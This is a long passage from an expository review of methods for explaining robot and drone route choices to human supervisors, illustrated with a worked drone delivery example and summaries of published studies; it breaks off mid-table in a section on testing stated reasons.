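Sometimes the planner doesn't have a complete map either. A robot in an unfamiliar building, or a drone searching flooded streets, has to predict what lies beyond the part it has seen. The reason for a detour may then be a prediction, with no hidden fact to report.

*Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments* (Stein, 2021) describes a robot in a university building whose goal is about 100 metres away. The robot can follow a hallway or enter a classroom. Most people would choose the hallway, since a classroom is usually a dead end, but the robot enters the classroom. To explain this, Stein's program finds changes to the robot's predictions that would have sent it down the hallway.

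The planner scores each unexplored opening by its expected cost. If p is the predicted chance that the opening leads to the goal, then:

expected cost = distance to the opening + p × cost of reaching the goal through it + (1 − p) × (cost of exploring a dead end + cost of the best remaining option)

Suppose the robot is standing beside both openings. Either would get it to the goal in 100 m if it leads there. A dead end costs 60 m, after which the robot takes a known way round of 300 m. If the robot gives the classroom a 90% chance and the hallway 75%, the expected costs are:

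classroom: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × (60 + 300) = 126

hallway: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (60 + 300) = 165

The robot chooses the classroom, and would have chosen the hallway if it had estimated the classroom's chance at below 75%. A supervisor who hears this can see that the planner is wrong about classrooms. If the robot had chosen well, the same kind of answer would reassure the supervisor by showing how unlikely the predictions would have to be for it to choose differently.

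In the real system, a neural network makes the predictions from camera images. Stein's program adjusts the network in small steps, reducing the difference in expected cost between the human's choice and the robot's, until the robot would make the human's choice. It then reports how the predictions have changed. In one simulated maze, the robot would have taken the other opening if the network had given the robot's choice a 36% chance instead of 98% and the other opening a 94% chance instead of 86%, along with slightly different distances.

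Adjusting the network could change dozens of predictions, too many to report, so the program ranks them by their influence on the decision and uses only the most important ones to guide the adjustment. This keeps the answer short while still including whatever determined the result. One of WHY's explanations in the previous section was misleading because it left out something that did.

The same adjustment can correct the robot. In simulated university buildings, Stein picked 50 trips on which the robot had done badly and applied one such correction in each, which improved overall performance on those trips by more than 25%. However, the simulation did not involve people, and a supervisor might not recognise a bad prediction or know when to step in.

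The percentages can also mislead. Stein notes that the planner assumes a building without loops, and in a building that has them, it may have to overstate some chances to avoid missing good routes. An explanation that gave a figure of 98% would then be faithful to the planner's calculation, but a supervisor who took it as the true chance of reaching the goal would trust the route too much.

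## Answering when a rule, a limit or another vehicle blocks the way

Route C has the lowest total of the three routes to the clinic, so the closed zone is the only reason the drone does not fly it. If the supervisor asks why the drone did not choose C, "C crosses a zone that is closed until four o'clock" is a complete answer.

Limits on the vehicle itself can have the same effect. Suppose a headwind cuts the drone's range to 5 km:

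| Route | Length | Total | Within range? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 km | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| B | 5.2 km | 5.2 | no | yes |
| C | 4.6 km | 4.6 | yes | no |

The drone now has to fly A, the route with the highest total. A supervisor who knows the weights might well suspect a fault, and a program that could only compare totals would add to that suspicion, because B and C both have lower ones. The supervisor needs to know that the wind has put B out of range and that C is closed. Knowing this, the supervisor can also consider holding the package until the wind drops or the zone opens.

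### From the expected route to the rule it breaks

A program can answer questions about blocked routes in four steps:

1. Check whether the expected route satisfies every hard constraint. If it does, compare costs.
2. If it doesn't, name the constraints it breaks.
3. Find the smallest set of constraints whose removal would allow what the supervisor asked for.
4. State who could lift those constraints, or when they will end.

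The third step matters only when the supervisor's question doesn't specify a complete route. If it does, every constraint that route breaks would have to be lifted. But suppose the supervisor asks on the windy day, "Why can't you avoid the homes?" Route B breaks the range limit and route C breaks the closure, so lifting either constraint would be enough. An answer that listed both as obstacles would wrongly suggest that both had to be lifted.

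The fourth step helps the supervisor choose between them. Nobody can change the wind, but a drone with a larger battery could fly B, and the authority that closed the zone could grant an exception for C. If a suitable drone is at the depot, the answer about the battery is more useful.

Lifting a constraint makes a route possible, but the planner may still choose another. On a calm day, it would choose B over a 6.5 km route through the closed zone even if the zone opened. The program should plan again without the constraint, and add a cost comparison if the planner still doesn't choose the expected route.

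Hauser (2013), in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, defined the third step precisely as removing the fewest geometric constraints needed to connect the start to the goal. Unlike an ordinary route search, which counts kilometres instead of broken constraints, this problem is NP-hard, because a constraint counts only once, however often the route breaks it.

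Suppose a drone can reach a bridge either by breaking rules 1 and 2 or by breaking only rule 3, and every way onward breaks rules 1 and 2. Over the whole route, the first option breaks two rules and the second breaks three. An ordinary search keeps only the path to each point that has broken the fewest rules so far, so at the bridge it would keep the path that breaks rule 3 and discard the one that leads to the better route. A correct search also has to record which rules each path has broken, though with only a handful of zones around one delivery, the extra computation is unlikely to matter.

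### Excuses

The smallest set of changes is not always the most informative. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, studied planners that cannot find any plan. They define an *excuse* as a change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible without altering the goal or simply declaring it achieved.

In their example, a robot has to reach room 1, but the doors to rooms 1 and 2 are both locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues set three standards for an excuse:

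- An *acceptable* excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to the robot fails this test, because one key would be enough.
- A *good* excuse goes back as far as it usefully can. "Door 1 is locked" is weak, because the robot could open that door itself if it had the key. "Door 2 is locked" is better, because behind that door the robot would find the key it needs.
- A *perfect* excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, where the designer sets a cost for changing each fact.

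The closed zone on route C resembles door 1. If the operator could have obtained an exception by applying an hour earlier, the explanation "nobody applied for an exception" traces the cause one step further back and gives the supervisor something to do next time. The weight given to each constraint could also reflect how easily people can change it, with a low weight for swapping a battery and a very high one for reopening airspace. Counting constraints would treat the two as equal.

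Checking whether an excuse exists is about as hard as planning itself, provided that the program may invent only a limited number of new objects, such as spare keys. Göbelbecker and colleagues showed that their method could find excuses in reasonable time on standard planning problems and robot tasks. Their work leaves open whether people would agree that the excuses were good.

### Rules and permissions

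Many rules cannot be drawn on a map because they depend on the time of day or on who is flying, and some allow exceptions. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses a language that can express such rules. Two of its examples are that a self-driving car is normally permitted to drive through a green light and that it must stop if pedestrians are crossing.

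One program explains an action by forbidding it, planning again and listing the policies that the new plan breaks. In a demonstration on a hospital's nurse schedule with twenty policies, the user asked why a nurse called Howard was not on the day shift on a certain date. The program answered that if he were, a colleague, Yanni, would have to work that night, although she prefers days.

Twelve people read two of these explanations. For each one, 75% said it made sense at once, but 25% wanted more information in the first and 42% in the second, the one about Howard. That explanation ended with a note that other schedules might break different policies, and one participant asked for all the reasons instead. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether readers could use the explanations to judge a schedule.

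Two details would be dangerous in a system for drones. The program stopped its search for Howard's alternative schedule before the search finished, and used the latest schedule it had found. The program still answered that "all possible schedules" would break a policy, which the search had not established. The program also adds penalty points for breaking any policy. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points and understaffing a shift adds at least 6, but the explanation leaves these figures out. A drone supervisor who read only that a route "would violate a policy" could not tell whether the policy was a preference for quiet streets or a legal ban.

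Whether a route is permitted can also depend on the pilot's licence. Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, planned drone routes across a 13 by 13 km area of Paris under a simplified set of rules. Below 100 metres, a pilot with a standard licence had to keep the drone over parks or close to larger roads. An expanded licence removed this restriction, but the drone still had to keep its distance from government offices and embassies.

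Map data can be wrong by several metres, so the program calculates the probability that each point on a route satisfies the rules. It clears the route if the average probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation with other settings, such as a different licence or a night flight, and reports how much each change would help.

The program traced most refusals in Paris to the standard licence. Under that licence, it refused about 38% of the routes that balanced every objective, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with about 8% under the expanded licence. For routes that only minimised energy use, the expanded licence reduced refusals from 79% to 11%.

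The size of the improvement means little, because the researchers had written the rules so that the expanded licence lifted most of them. But the demonstration shows that a program can trace a refusal to a fact about the pilot that is not on the map. Kohaut and colleagues point out that there may be nobody on site with the expanded licence, so a useful answer would include whether a qualified colleague is on duty. The evaluation used only computer experiments, and no pilots read the explanations.

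Averaging is also a poor way to check that a route avoids a no-fly zone. If 0.3 km of route C's 4.6 km lies inside the closed zone and the rest certainly satisfies the rules, C's average probability of satisfying them is 93%, and a 90% threshold would clear it. The lowest probability along the route is a much safer test for a ban.

### When the instruction is part of the problem

Sometimes the supervisor sets one of the conflicting constraints. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written instruction into formal requirements and plans a flight that satisfies them. In one simulation, the operator told a drone to avoid an obstacle and reach its goal within 20 seconds. The obstacle lay directly between the drone and the goal, and the drone, with a top speed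 of 5 metres per second, could not get round it in time.

The planning software then looked for a minimal conflicting set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them went. The windy clinic delivery has such a set if the supervisor orders the drone to avoid homes:

- fly over no homes
- fly no more than 5 km
- stay out of the closed zone

Dropping the first item allows A, dropping the second allows B, and dropping the third allows C. A set like this is a good basis for an explanation because every item in it contributes to the conflict. If an instruction causes several separate conflicts, at least one item has to be dropped from each.

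Ping and colleagues' system never relaxes safety constraints, such as obstacles and no-fly zones. For each of the other conflicting requirements, a language model uses the original instruction to choose whether to relax the time limit or the condition on where the drone must be. The planning software calculates how much to relax it. In the simulation, the model chose the time limit, which was extended from 20 to 30 seconds.

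For the clinic delivery, the drone can fly route A if the designer classified avoiding the homes as a preference. If the designer classified it as a safety rule, no constraint can be relaxed and the drone has to stay at the depot. The explanation should include the classification because the supervisor may be allowed to waive a preference but not a safety rule.

The system starts its repairs automatically, which may be fine for a survey flight. But a supervisor sending urgent medicine might rather call a motorcycle courier than accept a later arrival, and can do so only if the system presents the new deadline as a proposal. Translation errors are another reason for the system to ask the supervisor. The language model produced exactly the right formal version of 98.0% of 4,000 test instructions. For the rest, the software could report a conflict with a requirement that the operator never gave.

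Ping and colleagues demonstrated repair on this one simulated task. They also flew a real drone, which searched three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones, but its instruction needed no repair. They did not test whether operators understood the repairs or agreed with them.

### When another vehicle is in the way

Suppose the clinic drone's path along the river crosses another drone's path at a bridge, and both would arrive at the same moment. The separation rule is a hard constraint that forbids them from crossing together, but either could wait. Waiting would delay the clinic drone by 40 seconds and the other drone by 60, so a planner that minimises total delay makes the clinic drone wait. If a supervisor asks why it is waiting, the answer needs to include both the separation rule, which requires one drone to wait, and the delays, which determined which one.

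*Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (Bogatarkan and Erdem, 2020) describes a program that answers questions of this kind for warehouse robots. The program handles 14 types of question, including why a robot waits, why it recharges where it does and why its path is not shorter. It adds the user's alternative as a hard constraint, such as a path of fewer than 22 steps for that robot, and plans again for all the robots.

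If the program finds a plan, it reports that the robot does not have to take the longer path and shows the alternative. If it finds none, it lets the planner break the rules on collisions, obstacles, batteries and required stops at a penalty, then lists the rules that the plan with the lowest penalty breaks. In one example, four robots cross a grid, and the program reports that a path shorter than 22 steps would make Robot 1 miss its goal and some of its stops.

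It is useful to tell a supervisor when a robot need not do what it is doing, because planners for large fleets are often imperfect. The experts consulted by Brandao and colleagues reported that most real fleets use fast methods that do not guarantee the best plan, so a robot may be taking a detour because the planner missed a better route.

But telling a user that a robot "does not have to" do something can also mislead. In one of Bogatarkan and Erdem's examples, a robot could avoid a turn only by taking a longer path. The program rightly includes this in its answer, because the user might otherwise think the turn was a mistake.

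The program can also distinguish between an alternative in which the other robot keeps its plan and one in which both robots can change theirs. In another example, an engineer asks why Robot 1 is waiting. If Robot 1 set off at once and Robot 2 kept to its current plan, they would collide at one cell and again at the next time step. If both could change their plans, they would still collide once. A drone supervisor needs to know which case an answer covers, because a collision under the current plans makes it dangerous to send the drone now but doesn't rule out a safe launch under different ones.

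The answer that Robot 1 "has to wait" depends on an unstated condition, that Robot 2 does not wait. The engineer had already asked why Robot 2 was waiting, and the program had found an equally good plan in which Robot 2 did not wait. The program kept that condition when it answered the next question.

Speed is a serious problem with more robots or a larger map. With two robots on a map of 30 cells, the program took less than half a second on average for every type of question. With four robots, the averages ranged from 3 to 100 seconds. With two robots on a map twice as large, they ranged from one minute to almost two hours. Stopping each search after 100 seconds reduced the averages to three minutes or less, but a search that stops early may report more broken rules than necessary. A pilot who gets a new route every 22 seconds could not wait three minutes for an answer. Bogatarkan and Erdem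 measured only the computation and did not report a test with users.

Brandao and colleagues built a simpler prototype that explains which robot gives way. It searches for the lowest priority at which a robot would get the path the user expected. At the bridge, the clinic drone would go first if a second of its delay counted more than 1.5 times (60/40) as much as a second of the other drone's. A supervisor with an urgent package could act on that figure. Experts who saw the prototype's explanations criticised them for focusing on one robot. They would presumably also want to know that letting the clinic drone go first would delay the other drone by a minute.

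### Checking a joint plan by eye

Before approving a plan for several vehicles, a supervisor may want to check that none of them will collide. A single map is little help, because two paths can cross safely if the vehicles reach the crossing at different times. A video shows the timing, but the supervisor has to watch every vehicle at once.

Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, divide the plan into a few still pictures, each covering a period in which no two paths meet. For example, they split a 23-step plan for three vehicles into pictures of steps 1–9, 10–16 and 17–23. If no lines touch in any picture, the vehicles do not collide. Their program follows all the paths until one vehicle is about to enter a place that another has used in the current picture, then starts a new picture. This simple method is fast and always gives the fewest pictures for a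 given plan.

Finding a plan that needs few pictures in the first place is much harder. Such a plan may also take longer. Suppose ten vehicles must pass through a corridor 20 cells long. If they follow each other closely, they need about 30 steps, but almost every step needs its own picture. If each vehicle waits until the one ahead has left the corridor, ten pictures are enough, but the plan takes about 200 steps.

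The conflict was usually milder on standard test maps. The shortest plans needed only two to four pictures, and cutting one picture typically added at most ten steps to plans of 20 to 57 steps, though in the worst case the plan grew from 46 steps to 76. These results cover only the cases that the planning program could finish.

Two drone paths that cross on a flat map may be 50 metres apart vertically. Almagor and Lahijanian suggest showing each picture from an angle at which the paths do not cross, but leave the method for finding that angle to future work. They cite research on vision to argue that people notice crossing lines very quickly, but did not test the pictures on supervisors. The pictures only help the supervisor check that the plan is safe, and cannot explain why a vehicle takes a detour.

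### Catching mistakes in a team's plan

In a mixed team, a route may be long because of how the planner divided the work. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user ask why a particular robot is not doing a particular task. The program then assigns the task to that robot and works out a new schedule and new paths for the whole team.

If the change is impossible, the program reports whether the robot lacks a necessary ability, the tasks would happen in the wrong order, or no path exists. Otherwise, it compares the two plans and reports the new assignments and any difference of more than 10% in the time a task, a robot or the whole mission would take.

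Most methods for explaining plans assume that the planner has the right information. Schneider and colleagues allow for mistakes in the problem description, such as a wrong speed for one robot, which can lead to a poor plan even if the planner works perfectly. In their in-person study, 22 people each reviewed six plans for a search-and-rescue robot team. The explanations significantly improved people's ability to find and fix errors, which significantly improved the robot teams' performance.

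This is more convincing than Merhout and Inclezan's survey, because the participants had to catch faults rather than just rate sentences. Naming a constraint can expose the same kind of fault in the clinic delivery. If someone has entered the drone's range as 5 km when it is 6 km, the planner will send the drone over the homes unnecessarily. "B is longer than the 5 km range" would be a faithful explanation, and a pilot who knows the aircraft could see at once that the figure is wrong.

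## Answering follow-up questions in conversation

One answer often leads to another question. A supervisor who hears that route C crosses a zone that is closed until four o'clock may want to know whether the drone could wait, and how late the package would then be. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, handle such conversations with an ordinary planner and a loop of four steps:

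1. The user asks a question, such as "Why are you following the river?"
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, here "do not follow the river", and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The planner solves the new problem.
4. The program shows the old and new plans side by side with their costs. The user accepts one of them or asks another question.

Krarup and colleagues write Π × φ for the planning problem Π with the constraint φ added. Every plan for Π × φ is also a valid plan for Π, so the user can adopt the new plan as well as learn from it. The planner that chose the route also produces the answer, using the same costs and weights. Unlike model reconciliation, this method doesn't require information about what the user believes.

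In a small study, fifteen participants asked 168 questions about three plans. The loop covers 151 of these questions because each fits one of seven patterns that the program can turn into a constraint.

### Four questions about the clinic delivery

Suppose the drone is ready to leave the depot at 3:50. At the cruising speed of Wing's aircraft, route A takes 2 minutes 18 seconds, B takes 3 minutes and C takes 2 minutes 39 seconds. The supervisor asks four questions, and the planner runs again for each:

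| Question | Conditions for the new plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why follow the river? | no river | A, total 6.0 |
| Could you avoid the homes as well? | no river, no homes | no permitted route |
| What if you left at four? | leave at 4:00 | C, total 4.6 |
| Could you get there within two and a half minutes from now? | leave now, arrive by then | A, total 6.0 |

The first answer is the familiar cost comparison between A and B.

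No plan meets the conditions in the second question, so the system has none to show. Krarup and colleagues leave these cases to other methods, such as searching for the smallest set of constraints to lift. Here that search identifies the zone closure as the constraint to lift, so the system can answer that only C avoids both, and C opens at four.

The third total, 4.6, is lower than B's 5.2, even though adding a constraint can never lower the best total. This happened because the question also removed the condition that the drone leaves at once. The original loop only adds constraints, but a drone supervisor will often want to remove one. The answer should also include the arrival time, because the planner's total doesn't include waiting time and the package would reach the clinic almost ten minutes later than by route B.

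For the fourth question, only A is fast enough, and it is about 40 seconds faster than B. The supervisor decides that the time saved is not worth flying over homes and lets the drone take B. Krarup and colleagues regard this as the ideal outcome: the user explores the alternatives and comes to see why the first plan was right. Users may also settle on a later plan or reject them all. The program cannot detect which outcome has occurred, so an operator should not assume that a supervisor who stops asking questions is satisfied.

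The program also has to work out which earlier conditions still apply. The words "as well" in the second question mean that the ban on the river still applies, while the fourth question drops the four o'clock departure. A program that kept the later departure would wrongly answer that the package could not arrive in time. In Krarup and colleagues' interface, users choose which version of the problem a question applies to and fill in the question from menus. A system that accepts free-form speech could display the conditions it is applying so that the supervisor can correct them.

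Supervisors can also use conversation to work around information missing from the planner's map. The planner in the festival example has no entry for crowds, so a supervisor cannot ask it to avoid them, but can ask for a route that avoids the river bank, which has the same effect. The request must use terms the planner can process, but the supervisor's reason for it need not.

A planner can satisfy a constraint without giving a useful answer. Krarup and colleagues describe a warehouse where a user asks why the robot Tom did not prepare a certain shelf. The planner produces a new plan in which Tom prepares the shelf, but nobody uses it, and the work takes 23.0 time units instead of 20.0. Similarly, a drone that has to pass a certain bridge might fly there, turn round and resume its old route. Krarup and colleagues offer a stricter constraint that requires the added action to help achieve a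 goal. For a drone, a rule against visiting the same point twice would usually be enough.

The extra planning is fairly quick. On standard test problems, such as moving crates between depots, planning for the median question took less than four seconds longer than planning for the original problem. Individual questions ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower. The researchers generated these questions at random and timed only the first plan found, which may not be the best one.

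A planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the loop to systems that combine continuous movement with sudden changes of mode. No program can determine in every case whether a plan exists for these systems, so Sarwar's framework includes a separate method for proving that there is none. Without such a proof, the accurate answer to the second question would be "I found no route", which might lead a supervisor to give the planner more time.

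### Changing the words or changing the route

Some follow-up requests concern the explanation itself. "Make it shorter", for example, could mean fewer words or a shorter flight. If the supervisor wanted fewer words and the program shortened the flight instead, the drone might fly over the homes.

*Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020) describes a system that distinguishes requests for a different explanation from requests for a different route. Users set four preferences: the robot's objective, the part of the route to explain, the amount of detail, and the vocabulary, such as grid squares or landmarks. If a user changes the objective, for example from the shortest route to the safest, the system plans a new route. Changes to the other three only affect how it describes the route. In both cases, it first asks the user to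 confirm the change.

Users can also ask why the robot made one move instead of another. The system fills in a template, answering that the move is part of the best plan for the shortest route and that another move "cannot guarantee" the shortest route. It does not plan the alternative or compare the two. The answer would be much the same for every move on every route, so it could not help a supervisor tell a good detour from a bad one. The answer can also be false, because two routes may tie for shortest.

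In the online study, 88 people rated personalised explanations alongside basic ones that only described the robot's movement. They were more satisfied with the personalised explanations (p = 0.012), but their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly. At the end, 92% said they preferred the personalised explanations overall, although they had chosen them only 57% of the time on individual maps. In the examples, only the personalised sentence included a reason, so the preference may have had little to do with personalisation. About 83% liked being able to ask further questions, but the study did not test whether they learned anything from the answers.

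Fifty-three of the 88 people changed their preference settings at least once, which suggests that letting supervisors adjust an explanation as they work is better than fixing its form in advance.

### Controllers with no readable plan

This question-and-answer loop needs a planner that accepts new constraints. Outsiders cannot query some vehicles' controllers this way, because another company owns the code or the controller is a neural network. One solution is a *surrogate model*, a simpler program that is trained to predict what the controller will do and can be queried in its place.

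Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, 2023) built a surrogate model for software that steers unmanned boats and underwater vehicles. They recorded 5,056 examples of the vehicle's state and its behaviour at that moment from ten simulated missions. The state had five parts, including the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. The surrogate had to use the state to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was in, such as surveying an area or avoiding an obstacle.

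A decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of simple tests, was right 90% of the time. A neural network did no better, so the researchers used the tree, whose reasoning people can read. The program explains a behaviour by working out which parts of the state contributed most to the prediction and putting them into a sentence. A program of this kind can answer a what-if question by changing part of the state and running the surrogate again. Gavriilidis and colleagues describe what-if questions but report no test of the answers.

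In a trial with two boats on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy rose to 99%. This trial was easier in one way: the boats never had to hold their position, which the surrogate had sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation. Gavriilidis and colleagues also show a false explanation from one mission. The vehicle had already begun a survey, but a misleading value in one part of the state led the surrogate to predict and explain the wrong behaviour. They suspect the surrogate lacked some information that the controller had.

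These accuracy figures measure whether the surrogate predicts the right behaviour, not whether it does so for the right reason. A surrogate that had learned the river theory described earlier would correctly predict that the drone takes B to the clinic, but for the wrong reason. The reasons found for a single prediction can also depend on the method used to explain it. For the false explanation, the tree had used three parts of the state, but Shapley values, a standard measure of how much each part contributes, showed a contribution only from the current objective.

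A surrogate may still be the only option when the vehicle's maker does not give the operator access to its software. The display should then present the surrogate's answers as estimates. What-if answers need particular caution because the question may describe a situation that never occurred in the recorded missions.

### Teams that learned to work together

A team of learned controllers poses a further problem, because the team may have no common plan. Each robot acts on what it can see nearby and may not know what the others are doing. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answer three kinds of question about such teams:

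- When do these robots do a task?
- Why don't they do it under these conditions?
- What do the robots do after it?

The method learns from the robot team's runs (100 in the experiments). For each run, it combines the robots' separate records into a diagram of which tasks came before which. Suppose drone 1 photographs a roof and then joins drone 2 at a bridge, while drone 3 photographs a pier. Drone 1's record shows that the roof came before the bridge. No record includes both the pier and the bridge, so their order is unknown.

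To answer a "when" question, the program looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when the robots completed the task from all other moments. The answer uses "must" for known conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. In the bridge example, the answer might be that a drone must photograph the roof first and may also need to photograph the pier. For a "why not" question, the program compares the situation the user describes with the successful runs and reports what is missing. For a "what" question, it lists the tasks that came next and those that may have come next.

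In the study, 21 people used these answers to predict the behaviour of four robots in a search-and-rescue scenario. They also made predictions using a simpler method, which explains each robot separately and joins the results. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new method for all three kinds of question, and the differences were large. They took no longer to respond. However, the simpler method was a weak comparison because it included nothing about how the robots cooperate.

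The method did less well on a larger warehouse problem, in which four robots had 19 tasks between them. The robots worked so independently that the program could not establish any definite conditions. Its "when" explanation listed 153 uncertain conditions, which may or may not matter, so a supervisor would learn very little from it.

"Must" is also weaker here than it is for a closed zone, because it describes a pattern in the recorded runs that could come from the robots' habits. If drone 1 always photographs the roof first because it is closer, the program may report that the roof must come first, even though the drone could go straight to the bridge. An operator would have to simulate the team without the roof task to find out whether the order is necessary.

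### Recording what the planner knew

Many follow-up questions are about past events. Suppose the drone flies B at 3:50, and at 4:05, after the zone has opened, the supervisor asks why it did not take C. A program that plans again with the current map will find that C is best and treat the drone's choice as a mistake. To answer correctly, it needs the map as it was at 3:50.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that would keep such records. Its example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. All the rover's information passes through one central component, which makes the main decisions and stores what it needs to explain them. Other parts may communicate directly if they send the central component a copy.

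In one scenario, the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when a sensor detects something ahead. The software interprets the reading as an obstacle and adds this to the rover's beliefs. A rule forbids collisions, so the rover abandons B and drives to waypoint C. If the operator asks why, the system can report each of these steps and could add a picture of the supposed obstacle.

A log is more useful if it stores the reading and the belief separately. If the picture shows only a shadow, the operator can see that the rover followed its rule correctly but misread the scene. A record that contained only "obstacle ahead, changed to C" would hide the error. In the case of the Waymo car in Austin, the decisive belief, that the bus had no active signals, came from a person, so a complete log would also include what the supervisor told the vehicle.

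For the clinic delivery, a useful record would contain:

- the map and the list of closed zones, with the time the planner received them
- the sensor readings, and what the software concluded from them
- the drone's estimated range
- the costs, weights and hard constraints in force, and the version of the planner
- any time limit on the search, and the best routes it found
- every instruction or correction from a person

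With these, a program can rerun the original decision and then change one thing at a time.

The rover design also handles questions about actions that have not happened, such as "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The explaining component has the decision-making component evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then reports what rules it out, in this case that X is too close to a drum of waste. An inspector could use such questions to check the rover's safety rules before it enters the store. Luckcuck and colleagues set out the design and worked through these examples on paper, but left building a working system for later.

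### Language models as narrators

A complete log is usually too long to read. A language model can summarize it in a few sentences and rephrase them on request, but may add or distort something. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) try to limit these errors by giving the model only facts that another program has already established (*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*). That program uses an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. If one plan has a cost of 0 and another has a cost of 3, the program applies a rule to infer that the second is more expensive.

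The researchers recorded 18 runs of a task in which a person and a robot arm inspected a tray of computer parts, then compared every pair of runs, for a total of 153 comparisons. At the most detailed level, the text built directly from the ontology averaged 1,789 words and was repetitive. A language model with 20 billion parameters cut this to 132 words, and the result scored as much easier to read on a standard readability formula. When the researchers asked for an even shorter version, the average fell from 121 words to 61.

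The program also classed each run as typical or atypical by finding the narrowest range that contained about two thirds of the values for cost, duration and number of tasks. This might help a supervisor who asks a question such as "Does it often go this way?"

To check that the short versions kept their meaning, the researchers compared the words in the two texts. The average similarity at the most detailed level was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure cannot detect the most dangerous kind of error, which is swapping the descriptions of two routes. "A crosses homes and B avoids homes" contains the same words as "B crosses homes and A avoids homes", so the pair would score 1, higher than a short and accurate summary would. One explanation ran to 941 words of barely readable bullet points. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is slow for a pilot with dozens of flights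 to watch. The evaluation involved no users.

A stricter check would compare each statement with the log before the supervisor sees it. For the clinic delivery, a program could verify that every route name, distance and comparison in the statement matches the log, and use a fixed template instead if any of them does not.

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a language model as a live narrator. A four-legged robot led people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians, and the model described what was happening in at most eight words at a time. Twelve people took part, two of them blind or visually impaired and the other ten wearing eye masks. Each tried three versions:

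| Information given to the model | Time between calls to the model | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 | not reported |
| Obstacles and planned path | 3 seconds | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Obstacles over a longer period, and planned path | 2 seconds | 3.26 | 3.49 |

The second version had the highest ratings. It scored significantly higher than the third in satisfaction, but its lead over the first was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore gives only weak support for adding the planned path. The third version changed both the amount of information and the pace, so either or both changes could explain its lower ratings.

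Even when the system had the planned path, it sometimes announced a turn that was not there. Without the path, the model could still produce advice such as "Continue forward safely", although it had no information about where the robot was going. Even a correct path does not include the planner's reason for choosing it. A model given a chair on the left and a turn to the right will naturally attribute the turn to the chair, but the robot might be turning because the corridor bends.

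Both blind participants said they trusted the robot more because it spoke definitely, and one remarked that it was not guessing. A language model can sound just as sure when it is wrong. Trust and satisfaction ratings were almost perfectly correlated across participants (r = 0.95), so neither would show whether people had noticed the false statements. It would be safer for a supervisor if the wording reflected the evidence, with "the planner chose" for a logged fact and "probably because" for the model's own inference.

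### Language models that choose the detour

A language model can also take part in choosing the route. Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, designed a planner for robots that receive vague instructions such as "move carefully". It works in four stages:

1. One model describes camera images of places along the way, such as a wet aisle or a queue of customers.
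2. A second model judges whether each place is worth a detour, and writes a reason before its answer.
3. The second model compares places in pairs and decides which of the two the robot should avoid more. This produces a ranking that also includes the length of the route.
4. An ordinary search finds the best route under that ranking.

The search guarantees that the route exists on the map, whereas a model that wrote the whole route itself produced an invalid one in 67% of the test problems.

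Endo and colleagues tested the planner on 1,350 simulated problems in a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital. Its routes matched the researchers' judgement of what to avoid and what to cross in 79% of cases. The best competing method, which had a language model score each place separately, matched it in 64% to 71%, depending on the building. The planner still took a detour in 38% of the problems where none was needed. When the researchers replaced the first model's image descriptions with their own, needless detours fell to 6% and the match rose to 95%, so many of the mistakes came from those descriptions. In one case, the description included a cleaning sign but not the dry tiles beneath it, and the robot went round a safe floor.

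If a supervisor asked about that detour, the robot might answer that the floor was slippery. Like the explanation based on a wrong battery range, this answer could accurately give the robot's reason even if the floor wasn't slippery. The stored image would quickly show the supervisor whether it was.

A harder problem is that the written reason may not have determined the judgement. The model writes the reason before the answer, so the reason can influence it. But the model might have given the same answer without the reason, because of some other detail in the description or a general tendency towards caution. Endo and colleagues measured whether the routes were right but did not test the reasons.

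Part of the explanation is certain, because the ranking does determine the route. A system can faithfully report that it ranked the wet floor above distance. Ranking a factor above distance is a much stronger statement than giving it a weight, because the ranking justifies a detour of any length. If homes ranked above distance, the drone would prefer B to A even if B were 20 km long, provided the battery allowed it. With the operator's weight of 2, it would switch to A once B exceeded 6.0 km. A supervisor who asks "How far would you go to avoid those homes?" would therefore get very different answers from the two planners.

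### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

The most direct test is to remove the stated reason and plan again. If the reason is a good answer to "why not this route?", the planner should now choose that route. For the clinic delivery, this gives:

| Question | Stated reason | Choice without it | Does the reason pass? |
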